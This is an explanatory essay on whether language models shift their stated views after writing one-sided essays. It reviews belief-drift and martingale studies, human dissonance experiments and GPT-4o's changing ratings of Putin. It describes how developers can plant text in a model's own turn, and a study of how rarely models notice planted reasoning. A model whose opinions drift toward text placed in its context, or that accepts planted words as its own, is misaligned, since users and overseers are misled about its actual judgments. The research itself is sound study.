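# Do language models persuade themselves through their own generated text?

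## What self-persuasion would mean for a language model

Self-persuasion is a change in someone's position that comes from producing arguments for it, beyond any change that reading the same arguments would cause. Psychologists have studied it in people for decades, but whether anything similar happens in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a newer question. It arises when, for example, a model leans slightly against banning private cars from city centres, but leans in favour when asked in a second conversation after writing an essay supporting the ban. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) found a shift of this sort in OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose ratings of Vladimir Putin rose after it wrote an essay praising him and fell after it wrote one attacking him.

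The essay was still in the model's context when it answered, and a one-sided essay by someone else might have changed the answer just as much. The change therefore does not by itself show that the model persuaded itself. To work out what writing the essay contributed, if anything, we need to know what information a model has available when it answers.

### How a model produces text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back in. A thousand-word essay takes more than a thousand rounds of this. Each added token becomes input for everything that follows, just like the tokens of the user's question.

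The context window is all the text the model can take into account at once. According to *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, this includes every earlier message and the response in progress. The newest Claude models have a window of a million tokens, so an essay written early in a long session can stay in the window for a long time.

Chat software divides the sequence into turns, using special marker tokens to show where the user's turn and the assistant's turn start. These markers don't guarantee who wrote the text. By default, Anthropic's interface doesn't store conversations, so the developer's program sends the whole history with each request, and Anthropic tells developers that the earlier assistant messages need not have come from Claude. A developer can therefore plant text by writing a paragraph, putting it in the assistant's turn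 and letting the model continue as if the words were its own.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. They generate this chain of thought one token at a time, like the rest of their output, and the final answer depends on it as it does on any other text in the context window. Anthropic turns it on by default in Claude 5 and later models, but developers don't see it unless they request a summary.

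### Drift and its three parts

Let x be a question, y one possible answer to it, and c whatever text has accumulated in the window. Then p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation with none of its earlier output, and p(y | x, c) is the probability once c is there. Drift is the move from the first to the second:

p(y | x) → p(y | x, c)

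The notation follows *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which measures the change in two ways. The first is stated beliefs, defined as the answers a model gives when it chooses between two statements or gives a rating from 0 to 100. This definition makes no assumption about an inner state behind the answers. The second is behaviour, such as which software tool the model picks when each option implies a stance.

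Drift lumps several things together. Take an essay e that argues for answer y. It can sit in the user's turn as somebody else's work (e_user) or in the assistant turn as the model's own (e_own). That gives two differences:

content effect = p(y | x, e_user) − p(y | x)

authorship effect = p(y | x, e_own) − p(y | x, e_user)

Added together, they make up the whole drift after an essay in the model's own turn. With some invented figures: the model favours the car ban 40% of the time in a fresh context, 55% of the time after a user pastes in the essay, and 60% of the time when the same essay stands in its own turn. The content effect is 15 points and the authorship effect 5. Anyone who compared only the 40 with the 60 would report 20 points of self-persuasion, when only 5 of them fit the definition. (In practice the baseline should probably follow some neutral text of similar length, since any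 long passage might unsettle an answer. Lehr and colleagues used an essay on the normal distribution.)

The last difference concerns what the model reads before it writes. In some experiments the instructions present the side as the writer's own choice, in others they assign it:

choice effect = p(y | x, e_own, "you may choose") − p(y | x, e_own, "you must argue this side")

Lehr and colleagues reported a larger shift in GPT-4o under the first kind of instruction. The formula keeps the essay fixed, but GPT-4o wrote new essays under each instruction, so the wording could vary along with the choice. The researchers tried to correct for this with ratings of essay quality, a weaker control than using the same words.

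### Identical text, identical computation

A person who wrote an essay has different memories from a person who found the same essay on a desk. A language model has no separate memory of having written a text. As it generates an essay, it computes a set of internal numbers for each token and uses them to process later tokens. Those numbers depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the model computes the same numbers if someone pastes in the same essay.

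Companies that serve these models routinely rely on this to save the numbers computed for one request and reuse them in the next. According to *SARP* (2026), a paper on storing these numbers, reuse requires the same opening tokens, model and configuration. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) explains that the numbers for the opening text cannot depend on anything after it, because the model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it. Saving and reloading the numbers doesn't change them, so the model continues from exactly the same numbers as if it had processed everything from scratch, provided the positions match and the arithmetic is deterministic.

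If the tokens, their positions and the turn markers are all the same, p(y | x, c) is the same whether the model sampled c or a person typed it, because sampling leaves no trace except the chosen tokens.

In practice, however, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that switching on this kind of reuse changed the generated text on 30 to 52% of prompts. One known source of such variation is server load. In an explanation quoted by the software developer Willison, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab says that the number of requests a server handles together varies from moment to moment and alters the results. A tiny numerical difference can change one word, which then changes the rest of the answer. But there is no obvious reason for this noise to favour the side the essay took, so it should average out over repeated runs.

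Any authorship effect must therefore come from something in the sequence. The turn markers are the obvious candidate, and style is another, since text can read like the model's own in any position. G. and Lindsey (2026) tested both in *From Simulation to Enaction*. They gave Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answers to the same 20 prompts, some written by itself and some by four other models, and placed them in the assistant turn, in the user turn or outside any turn. They then measured entropy, which is low when a model is confident about the next token. Entropy was lower on the model's own text in all three formats, and lower still in the assistant turn. In the base version of the model, before chat training, entropy was similar for its own text and other models' text, and the format had only a modest effect.

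A model can react to its own style without remembering that it wrote the text. It computes predictions for pasted text too, so it can register how surprising each token was, and its own text is less surprising. G. and Lindsey found an internal representation of this surprise, and when they increased it, the model became less confident about the next word. The experiment establishes that chat models respond to both cues, which an authorship effect on opinions would require. It doesn't yet show such an effect, because confidence about the next word is different from agreement with a claim.

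It also exposes a weakness in the formula above. Moving an essay from the assistant turn to the user turn removes the marker but leaves the style, so the subtraction may understate the effect. Another model could rewrite the essay to remove the style, but that would also change the wording.

Reacting to one's own text is also different from being able to identify it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) planted text that went against a model's usual preferences, then asked the model whether any of the earlier words attributed to it were not its own. Claude Opus 4.5 caught between 9 and 35% of the insertions, depending on their position, and never disowned text it had written. Style was a major cue. Anthropic's models detected planted reasoning much more often when another model had reworded it. The low rates depend partly on how the model is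 asked, since the most forceful prompting raised detection of planted reasoning to 95%. Without prompting, however, the models in the study rarely mentioned the planted text.

Hidden reasoning is the route an experimenter is most likely to miss. Recent Claude models keep their reasoning from earlier turns in the context window by default, while older ones drop it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the service for the newest models ties each block of reasoning to the exact conversation before it. If an earlier message changes, the service either rejects the request or discards the block. Suppose a researcher lets a model write an essay and then, for comparison, pastes that essay into a user turn. The first version may include the reasoning behind the essay and the second does not, even though the visible text is identical. The researcher could easily mistake an effect of this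 extra content for an effect of authorship.

### When a changed answer is a fault

It is often good for a model's answer to change as it reasons. A model that has to multiply two four-digit numbers in one go may well get the answer wrong. If it writes out the steps, each partial result goes into the context window, where the model can use it when generating later tokens, and the answer improves. The reasoning draws out an ability the model already had, without any outside information. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, cite gains of this kind in mathematics and coding. A rule against answers changing after reasoning would remove most of the reason for using a chain of thought.

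What a sound reasoner should not do is move in a direction that was predictable beforehand. If I know today that I will be more confident tomorrow, I ought to be more confident already. In symbols, for a present belief of p:

E[later belief | present belief = p] = p

Statisticians call this the martingale property. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies it to a model that conditions only on its own successive answers. The model's belief may change from one answer to the next, but it should not shift systematically.

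To measure this property, He and colleagues had six models reason about forecasting questions, posts from a forum where people invite others to change their minds, and whether a conference should accept a paper. A separate model scored the belief each text expressed, from 0 to 1. The researchers then calculated how the change in belief varied with the starting belief, as a slope that would be zero for an ideal reasoner. With chain of thought, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups, so models that started out favourable tended to become more so. The average slope was 0.037 per reasoning step for forecasting and 0.103 for the forum posts.

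That is drift towards the starting view, but it is not self-persuasion in the strict sense, because no model was shown the same reasoning presented as someone else's work. A model whose first answers were merely too cautious would also produce a positive slope, although slopes further from zero went with less accurate forecasts, which counts against that explanation. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) used the same score on optimisation tasks and ruled out entrenchment, finding that beliefs moved most at the first step, when data replaced the model's initial assumptions. Both results may well be right, because those tasks kept supplying new measurements, whereas He and colleagues studied reasoning without a search for new evidence.

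A coin makes for a sharper test. Toss it, and have the model argue for the car ban on heads and against it on tails. Then ask for its own view. The coin has no bearing on whether the ban is a good idea, so learning how it landed should leave the belief where it was. By the martingale property, the average belief after the essay should be in the same place:

average of p(y | x, c) after heads = p(y | x) = average of p(y | x, c) after tails

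A single essay can still change the model's answer. A model that sets out to defend the ban should end up more favourable if it finds the case stronger than expected, and less favourable if it finds the case weaker. These changes should cancel out within the heads group and within the tails group, because anyone who knows the assignment expects a one-sided essay. Pooling the groups would hide a failure to cancel, since an upward shift after heads could offset a downward shift after tails. Any gap between the two groups' averages comes from the assignment.

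A gap alone does not show what caused it. A model that is easily persuaded by other people's essays would also show a gap, so the content and authorship comparison is needed to tell whether writing added anything. The model may also treat the last question as a request to stay in role, in which case the gap reflects how it understood the task.

### How long a shift can last

People who adopt a position by arguing for it can keep the new view long after they finish writing. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change while it writes. *SwiftCache* (2026), a paper on serving conversations efficiently, describes a chat as a series of independent requests, each with the earlier text pasted in, because the model has no memory of its own. Once the context c is cleared, p(y | x, c) returns to p(y | x), however large the shift was.

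A model's context is not always cleared completely. When a long session nears the limit of the window, Anthropic's service can replace the earlier part with a summary, and a conclusion could remain in that summary after the essay that led to it is gone. Some assistants also carry notes from one conversation into the next. Geng and colleagues measured shifts immediately after the context had built up, and they leave open whether such shifts fade, persist or grow as more text is added.

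## What happens to people who argue for a position

In two studies from the 1950s, the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King had people improvise a speech for a view they disagreed with. The speakers' opinions moved towards the view they argued for, and further than those of people who only heard the speech. People who read out a prepared speech, concentrating on their delivery, also changed their opinions less than the improvisers. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) summarised these results in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* before reporting their own, much better-known experiment.

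A speaker and a listener get the same arguments, so the difference in how much their opinions change comes close to self-persuasion in the strict sense. It isn't exactly that, because someone improvising a speech also thinks of points they leave out, which the listener never hears. Janis and King thought speakers convince themselves through this private work, by rehearsing the case in their heads and thinking up new arguments. The people who read aloud fit this explanation, since they didn't have to come up with the words. But Festinger and Carlsmith called the evidence for this explanation "not altogether conclusive".

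Later comparisons of arguing with listening or reading gave mixed results. Little (1972), in *Counterargumentation Inhibition as a Mediator of the Role-Playing--Attitude-Change Relationship*, lists six studies in which active arguing changed attitudes more than passive exposure, and three in which the change also lasted longer. Little suspected that making a case keeps people from silently objecting to it, and tested this in two experiments, one with a speech and one with a letter. People who improvised tended to produce more objections than those who read, and in general their attitudes changed no more. Their attitudes did change more in one part of the letter experiment, where both groups were told to look for counterarguments. *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change* reports that improvising changed attitudes more than passive exposure only on an issue of high importance.

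### Paying people to say something untrue

Festinger and Carlsmith wanted to test a different idea, cognitive dissonance. This is the discomfort people feel when two things they know about themselves don't fit together, such as "I believe X" and "I have just told someone that X is false". What they said can't be undone, so one way to remove the discomfort is to stop believing X. A good reason for having said it also helps, because "I did it for the money" fits perfectly well with having lied. The two psychologists treated the total discomfort as depending on a ratio:

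D / (D + C)

D stands for everything that clashes with the statement and C for everything that justifies it. With invented figures, if D is 4 and C is 1, the ratio D / (D + C) is 0.8. A large payment that raises C to 12 lowers the ratio to 0.25. The theory therefore predicts that people will change their minds less when someone pays them more, provided the smaller payment is just enough to get them to make the statement.

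The researchers recruited 71 male students at Stanford. Each spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and taking them off again, then another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. Afterwards the experimenter told some of them that an assistant had failed to turn up, and offered them either one dollar or twenty to tell the next participant, a young woman in the waiting room, that the tasks were enjoyable. The woman was working for the researchers. She replied that a friend had found the experiment boring, which gave most students a reason to insist. A control group did the tasks without speaking to her. An interviewer who did not know what each student had done then asked him to rate the tasks, supposedly for a separate survey by the psychology department.

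The control group rated the tasks −0.45 on average, on a scale from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable). The students who were paid twenty dollars averaged −0.05, and those who were paid one dollar averaged +1.35. The difference between the two paid groups was statistically significant at the 0.03 level. The three groups ranked in the same order when asked whether they would take part in something similar again, but those differences were not significant.

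What the students said can't easily explain why the one-dollar group changed more. The researchers had secretly taped the conversations, and two raters who did not know the payments scored what each student said and how persuasively he said it. The twenty-dollar students came out slightly ahead on every measure, whereas Janis and King would have expected the one-dollar students to have argued better and convinced themselves that way. In the terms used for models, the result resembles a choice effect, with similar words spoken under different outside pressure. It does not measure the authorship effect, because nobody in the experiment rated the tasks after listening to a student praise them.

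The result comes from 20 people in each group, after the researchers dropped seven from the one-dollar group and four from the twenty-dollar group for reasons such as being suspicious, refusing the money or telling the woman the truth. If those 11 had been included and had rated the tasks as the control group did, the gap between the paid groups would have shrunk from 1.4 points to 1.0. That is still a gap, but with groups this small, decisions about a handful of people make a visible difference.

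### Discomfort, inference or one-sided search

In the 1960s the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed an alternative to dissonance called self-perception, the idea that people often work out what they think by looking at what they do, much as an onlooker would. An onlooker who hears a student praise a task may conclude that he liked it if he was paid one dollar, but not if he was paid twenty, because the money would explain the praise. Self-perception therefore predicts the same pattern of ratings as dissonance, without assuming that the student feels any discomfort.

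Another possible explanation is what psychologists called "biased scanning". Someone who agrees to defend a position looks for arguments on that side and not the other, so when asked for an opinion a few minutes later, they have a one-sided sample in mind. This explanation doesn't require people to feel discomfort or form any view of themselves. If it is right, the change in opinion should depend on the arguments people come up with, and payment or freedom to refuse should matter only if they affect the search. The Stanford tapes don't fit it well, since the students who argued slightly better changed their opinions less.

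*The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player* (Greenwald, 1969) includes two more explanations in a list of five. People may accept an argument more readily because they see it as their own, which Greenwald called "self as source". Or they may choose points that happen to suit their own beliefs. This "hand-tailoring" would make an essay more convincing to its author than to other readers.

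For people, both would make writing more effective than reading a stranger's essay. For a language model they come apart. If someone pastes a model's essay back into a user turn, the essay still contains whatever points suit that model, so hand-tailoring would show up in the content effect. Only "self as source" would show up in the authorship effect. (The fifth explanation on Greenwald's list, besides dissonance and biased search, was that people attend to and remember supporting arguments better.)

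Greenwald's own experiments complicate this, because opinions moved before anyone had written an essay. He asked 66 students whether college should offer a general education or prepare people for a career, then assigned each of them a side to defend in an essay. He next had them assess 12 short arguments, six for each side, and asked for their opinion again. The students never wrote the essays. Among students who started on the same side, those assigned to defend career preparation ended about two points closer to that view on a 20-point scale than those assigned to defend general education.

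These students may have just been picking out arguments they could use. In a second experiment, Greenwald told 50 new students to judge each argument on its merits, whichever side it supported. The assignment still affected their final opinions. The gap was 3.3 points among students who had favoured general education and 1.0 among those who had favoured the career view, though the difference between the two gaps was not significant.

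Students preparing to defend their own view accepted the arguments for it and rejected the others, but those preparing to argue against their own view accepted roughly as many arguments from one side as from the other. This also doesn't look like a simple one-sided search. The second assignment seems to have made students more open-minded than usual, and Greenwald suggested that this explains much of why role-playing works. If he was right, part of what looks like self-persuasion is people considering the other side fairly, which doesn't seem like a fault in their reasoning. Still, Greenwald assigned the sides arbitrarily, so a gap between the two sides is the same warning sign as in the coin test for models.

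### The replication in 39 laboratories

After the 1960s, most researchers in this area varied whether people felt free to refuse, instead of how much they were paid. They had people write an essay against their own view, and either reminded them that they could refuse or just told them to do it. This is the usual form of induced compliance. Dissonance theory predicts that people who felt free to refuse will change their views more, because they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote.

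In 1983 Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper ran such an experiment about a campus alcohol ban, with 30 students in three groups of ten, and reported an effect of d = 2.40. Here d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. That effect is enormous for social psychology, where d is usually around 0.3 or 0.4.

In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with changes to the design. They recruited 4,898 students through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. The journal approved the design and main analyses before anyone collected data, and the team aimed for enough participants to have a 95% chance of detecting fairly small effects.

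In most laboratories the students first gave their opinion on a rise in tuition fees, along with other topics, at least a week before the main session. (One laboratory used harder exams instead, and another used classes at six in the morning.) At the session they read that a university committee was considering a substantial increase and wanted arguments. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

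- **Free to refuse, essay for the increase.** The experimenter reminded students that taking part was "completely up to you", waited for them to agree and had them sign a form.
- **Told to write, essay for the increase.** The experimenter simply told them to begin.
- **Free to refuse, neutral essay.** Students got the same reminder and form, but suggested other topics for future committees to look into.

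Everyone had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs. Students in the first two conditions could argue only for the increase, and they believed their arguments would go straight to the committee. Afterwards, all the students rated their support for the increase from 1 to 9 and answered questions about how free they had felt and about their feelings while writing.

The main analysis covers 3,822 people. Most of those left out had guessed the purpose of the study or would not be students at the same university the following year, so the increase wouldn't affect them. The analysis also excludes one entire laboratory, because more than half of its participants refused to write the essay or had their session disturbed.

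| | Free, essay for the increase | Told, essay for the increase | Free, neutral essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support beforehand (1–9) | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Support afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Felt conflicted (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |
| Felt uncomfortable (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |

Students who felt free to refuse ended up no more favourable than students who were ordered to write (d = −0.03, 95% CI −0.10 to 0.04). The reminder had clearly worked, since the two groups differed by two points in how free they felt. The result therefore rules out all but a very small effect of choice, at least with this procedure.

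Writing an essay for the fee increase raised support for it by d = 0.26 compared with writing a neutral essay, or by d = 0.31 when Vaidis and colleagues measured each person's change. The results did not vary significantly between laboratories. The effect was small, and students who had argued for higher fees still firmly opposed them, with support at 2.6 out of 9.

The neutral group's support for the increase rose by 0.47 without any argument for it, almost half the rise in the other groups. The scale may explain part of this, because people who start close to the lowest possible score have little room to move down. Whatever the cause, a researcher who had only compared opinions before and after the essay would have estimated its effect at nearly twice the actual size.

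Researchers in this field have often excluded people who defied the instructions, sometimes about a fifth of a group. Vaidis and colleagues kept them in the main analysis because excluding them can create an effect that isn't there. People with the strongest views are the most likely to defy the instructions and the least likely to change their minds. In this study, excluding those who defied the instructions made hardly any difference. The effect of choice was then 0.015 and the effect of the essay was 0.31.

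### What the essay effect leaves open

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers says the effect of the essay tends to support the core hypothesis of dissonance theory, which is about inconsistency rather than choice. Students who argued against their own view reported feeling more conflicted and more uncomfortable than those who wrote the neutral essay, which is some evidence for this.

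Among the students who were free to refuse, those who reported more discomfort or conflict supported the fee increase less afterwards. This is the opposite of what one might expect if discomfort drives the change. It doesn't refute the theory, though, because the students were asked about their feelings after they were asked about fees. Those who had already come round to the increase might have remembered the essay as less unpleasant. The study wasn't designed to determine whether the discomfort or the change of opinion came first.

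Vaidis and colleagues also argue that the discomfort counts against self-perception, which doesn't involve any. That doesn't seem to follow, because a student could feel uneasy while writing and still infer her opinion from what she wrote, without the unease playing any part. The lack of an effect of choice is a bigger problem for self-perception, since an onlooker would learn much less about someone's opinion from an essay written under orders.

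Biased search fits these results better. Both groups spent the same few minutes looking for reasons to raise fees, and their opinions shifted by the same amount. The researchers call it plausible that the students "simply persuaded themselves" by generating reasons, and say their experiment can't rule this out.

The study also cannot show self-persuasion in the strict sense, because no group read another student's essay for the increase. Nobody knows whether five minutes of reading would have had as much effect as five minutes of writing. The best-supported result in this literature is therefore a form of drift. Separating the effect of the content from the effect of having produced it still depends on older, less consistent comparisons between speakers and listeners.

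### The dispute over choice

Several psychologists objected to the conclusion about choice. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) set out the main objections and replied to them.

The most serious objection came from Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones. The students ordered to write rated their freedom at 4.44 on a scale whose midpoint is 5, so they hardly felt forced. If they felt free enough to experience dissonance, both groups would change their attitudes, which is what happened. Pauer and colleagues added that modern consent forms stress voluntary participation, so students today may never feel truly compelled in a laboratory.

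In response, Sleegers and colleagues collected 61 earlier studies that had measured how free people felt. The figure for their own low-choice group was indeed high by comparison. But nine of the studies had reported an even higher figure for theirs, and all nine had counted as support for dissonance theory.

Another difficulty is that the objection works best if freedom has an all-or-nothing effect and both groups were above the threshold. If the effect is gradual, a two-point difference in felt freedom should have produced at least some difference in attitude. Pauer and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, among students who had argued for the increase, those who felt freer were also more favourable afterwards. That relationship was gradual, so the two defences are hard to combine.

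The reanalysis doesn't show that freedom caused the change either. A student who feels strongly about fees may feel less free while praising an increase and also be less likely to come to support it. Random assignment is meant to remove this ambiguity, and the comparison between the randomly assigned groups showed no effect. It is also unclear why the relationship was reversed among students who wrote the neutral essay.

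Critics also noted that the study took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, so students might have blamed their unease on masks and safety rules instead of the essay. Sleegers and colleagues reply that this should have wiped out the effect of the essay as well. Other critics suggested that a short unrelated task at the start had weakened the effect. The researchers reply that people are nearly always doing something else beforehand, so an effect this fragile would rarely appear in ordinary life.

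The critics could also point to decades of positive results. To assess these results, Sleegers and colleagues looked at 104 earlier studies that had used essays and varied choice. The average study had about 17 people per condition, and none had a preregistered analysis plan. A study needs 86 people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.43, and none of the 104 had that many. With 17 per condition, a study would detect an effect the size of the replication's essay effect only about one time in ten. When nearly all published studies of this size succeed anyway, some unsuccessful ones have probably gone unpublished.

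The replication, as its authors admit, doesn't disprove dissonance theory. It tested only one procedure, and stronger compulsion might still reveal a difference. But for now, the claim that free choice increases the effect of writing an essay rests on studies too small to support it.

### What a model would have to reproduce

GPT-4o's ratings of Putin shifted more when it could supposedly choose which essay to write. This fits the classic theory but not the largest experiment on people, so a choice effect in a model is weak evidence that the model resembles us. A larger shift after arguing for a position than after writing a neutral essay does match a well-established finding in people. The evidence is unsettled on whether writing an argument changes people's views more than reading one.

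| Finding in people | How secure it is | What would match it in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing against one's own view shifts it towards the assigned side | Secure but small: d = 0.26 to 0.31 against a neutral essay | A shift after a one-sided essay, measured against a neutral essay |
| Producing arguments changes opinions more than hearing or reading them | Not secure: several older studies found it, but Little mostly did not | A larger shift when the essay is in the model's own turn than when the same essay is in the user's turn |
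| Feeling free to refuse makes the shift larger | Not secure: no effect in the replication, though critics dispute the test | A larger shift after an instruction that offers a choice, with the essay held fixed |
| A small payment changes opinions more than a large one | Not secure: Festinger and Carlsmith had 20 people per group | A larger shift when the prompt gives a weaker reason for taking the side |
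| An assignment changes opinions before any essay | Tentative: two small experiments by Greenwald | A shift when the question comes after the instruction but before the essay |
| Arguing against one's own view feels uncomfortable | Secure as a report of feelings, but not as the cause of the change | No clear match, since a model's report of discomfort would not establish a feeling |
| The change lasts longer than one caused by passive exposure | Tentative: older studies report it, but the replication asked immediately | A shift that survives further text on other subjects, and ideally the removal of the essay |

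## GPT-4o's opinion of Putin after writing an essay about him

In October 2024, Lehr and colleagues ran an induced-compliance experiment on GPT-4o through the ChatGPT website. They reasoned that a model trained on so much text for and against Vladimir Putin should have a stable opinion of him, and that writing one essay shouldn't change it, especially if they told the model to disregard the essay.

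### One conversation, step by step

Each run was a new chat with ChatGPT's memory feature switched off. The researchers told GPT-4o that they were preparing materials for a future study and wanted an essay of about 600 words presenting Putin as either a good or a bad leader. They added, "You can freely choose which type of essay to write", but said they already had a few essays on one side and needed more on the other. Dissonance experiments use this standard method to steer people while leaving them with a sense of choice. In the control chats, GPT-4o wrote about the normal distribution, or bell curve.

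The researchers then asked GPT-4o to rate Putin, which they called an "unrelated task". They told it to give its "true perceptions" and not to base its answers on the essay. They wanted to stop the model from trying to please them, since someone who asks for an essay praising Putin might seem to admire him.

GPT-4o answered four questions on seven-point scales: how good a leader Putin is overall, how positive or negative he is for Russia, how effective his economic policies have been, and how visionary or short-sighted he is. After each answer, the researchers went back and replaced the question with the next one, so GPT-4o never had its other ratings in the context window.

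GPT-4o's description of Putin sometimes didn't match its numerical rating. For example, it sometimes called him "slightly to somewhat bad", which is 2.5 on the scale, but rated him 3.5. The researchers scored the words and the numbers separately and averaged the two scores. Ratings had also seemed to differ between accounts and from day to day, so the researchers always ran one chat from every condition together, on the same account and day.

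### What 150 chats showed

Study 1 had 50 chats in each of the three conditions. GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 3.9 after the control essay, just below "neither good nor bad". The rating was 4.7 after a positive essay and 3.2 after a negative one. Its rating of whether Putin is good for Russia was 3.0 after the control essay, 4.6 after a positive essay and 2.4 after a negative one. Its rating of his vision was 5.1 after the control essay and fell to 4.4 after a negative essay, but did not rise significantly after a positive one.

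Dissonance theory doesn't explain all of these results. GPT-4o already rated Putin as slightly bad for Russia, and its rating fell further after it wrote an essay attacking him. Someone who writes an essay they agree with has no conflict to resolve. A simpler explanation is that one-sided text makes later text lean the same way, no matter who wrote the first text.

Lehr and colleagues call this a "context window effect" and accept that it could explain the results of Study 1. But they argue that the effect shouldn't depend on whether the model could choose which essay to write, and they designed Study 2 to test this.

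### What the offer of a choice added

For Study 2, the researchers registered their plan in advance and ran 900 chats, 150 in each of six conditions. In half the chats, they again offered GPT-4o a choice of essay. In the other half, they told it which essay it must write and ended with a line such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin".

They combined the four ratings into a single score. Zero is the average of all 900 chats, and one unit is the standard deviation across them. To find how far an essay moved the score, we subtract the control score under the same kind of instruction:

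| | Ordered | Offered a choice | Added by choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score after positive essay | 0.846 | 1.241 | |
| Score after control essay | −0.100 | 0.005 | |
| Score after negative essay | −0.913 | −1.081 | |
| Shift from positive essay | 0.946 | 1.236 | 0.290 |
| Shift from negative essay | −0.813 | −1.086 | −0.273 |

About three quarters of each shift therefore appears even when GPT-4o has no choice of side (0.946 / 1.236 = 77% and 0.813 / 1.086 = 75%). This is also the part that resembles the coin test, because the researchers chose the side. On leadership, GPT-4o rated Putin 4.2 after it had to praise him and 3.2 after it had to attack him, though the two ratings should have been the same.

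The added effect of choice is less certain. From the standard errors in the paper, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.14 to 0.44 for positive essays and from 0.08 to 0.46 for negative ones. It is also uneven across the four questions, as the results in points on the original seven-point scale show:

| Question | Positive essay, ordered | Added by choice | Negative essay, ordered | Added by choice |
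|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall leadership | +0.51 | +0.21 | −0.48 | −0.26 |
| Good or bad for Russia | +0.96 | +0.54 | −0.58 | −0.01 |
| Economic policies | +0.81 | +0.02 | −0.13 | −0.30 |
| Visionary or short-sighted | +0.08 | +0.01 | −0.63 | −0.05 |

Choice made a significant difference in four of the eight comparisons, and the leadership question was the only one where it did so for both praise and criticism. Averaged over the four questions, choice added 0.2 of a point to the effect of praise and 0.15 to the effect of criticism. If GPT-4o were generally sensitive to choice, the differences would presumably be more even across the comparisons.

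### Why d = 2 is not a huge effect

Lehr and colleagues describe their effects as much larger than those usually found in human studies. In Study 2, the positive essay had an effect of d = 2.0 when GPT-4o was ordered to write it and d = 2.7 when it was offered a choice.

But d is the shift divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and the spread means something different here. People differ in their politics, their knowledge and how they use a rating scale. Repeated runs of one model differ only because of random sampling and small technical variations. In Study 1 the positive essay raised the leadership rating by 0.8 points, and the spread within each condition was about 0.44 points:

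0.805 / 0.44 = 1.8

If the spread had been 1.5 points, as it might easily be in a group of people, the same shift would have given a d of only 0.54. The experimenter can also change the spread by adjusting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each token. Lowering the temperature usually makes the runs more alike, which would increase d even if the essay moved the ratings no further.

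The pilot studies contain more extreme examples. In one, the gap between the "good for Russia" ratings after positive and negative essays was 2.4 points when GPT-4o was ordered to write and 2.9 when it was offered a choice. The gap grew by a fifth, but d rose from 5.9 to 18.8 because the ratings within each essay group were nearly identical in the choice condition. In another pilot, d can't be calculated because the ratings within each group didn't vary. GPT-4o rated Egypt's president Abdel Fattah el-Sisi 5 in all 15 chats that followed freely chosen praise of him, and 4 in all 10 control chats.

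Comparing shifts in scale points is fairer than comparing values of d, though still rough. The positive essay moved GPT-4o by 0.6 to 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, while the students in the 39-laboratory replication moved by about half a point on a nine-point scale. GPT-4o still moved further, but the difference is smaller than in the values of d, where its shift was at least seven times as large.

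Running 150 chats with GPT-4o is more like asking one person the same question 150 times, wiping their memory each time, than like asking 150 people. The chats give a precise estimate of how GPT-4o responded to these prompts, but they provide little evidence about other models, topics or wordings.

### Were the freely chosen essays better?

GPT-4o might have written more convincing essays when it had more freedom. To check, the researchers had another model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 essays about Putin for clarity, positivity and how highly the writer seemed to think of him. They also planned to ask how persuasive each essay was, but in a trial Claude consistently refused to rate praise of Putin as persuasive, so they instead asked how satisfying the argument would be to a reader who already shared the writer's view.

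When GPT-4o had a choice, its positive essays were slightly more positive, which could explain part of the larger shift. But its negative essays were slightly milder, and it still rated Putin lower after writing them, which is hard to explain by stronger essays. The two choice effects add up to 0.563, and adjusting for all four ratings reduced this by only 6%, to 0.528.

This rules out large differences in quality, but not differences in content. Average clarity was between 6.87 and 6.97 out of 7 in every condition, so that rating barely distinguished between essays. None of the questions recorded which arguments an essay used. An essay about sanctions might lower the rating of Putin's economic policies more than an equally hostile essay about jailed opponents. If the offer of a choice changed which topics came up, that could well explain why the effect was uneven.

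### When the user supplies the essay

The most direct challenge came from the psychologists Cummins, Elson and Hussey. In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (2025), they repeated Study 1 three times, varying whether the model wrote the essay, as before, or the user included it in a message. They ran one version on the ChatGPT website and another through OpenAI's programming interface. In the last version, they put the whole exchange into a single block of text, with labels showing who had written each part.

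The ratings followed the direction of the essay every time, even when all the text came from the user. Reading an essay is therefore enough to produce the same kind of shift, so Study 1 cannot count as evidence of self-persuasion.

However, the shifts in the two cases may differ in size, so authorship could still have an effect beyond that of the content. Cummins and colleagues go too far in suggesting that the model doesn't meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's, because G. and Lindsey found that a chat model responds to the turn markers.

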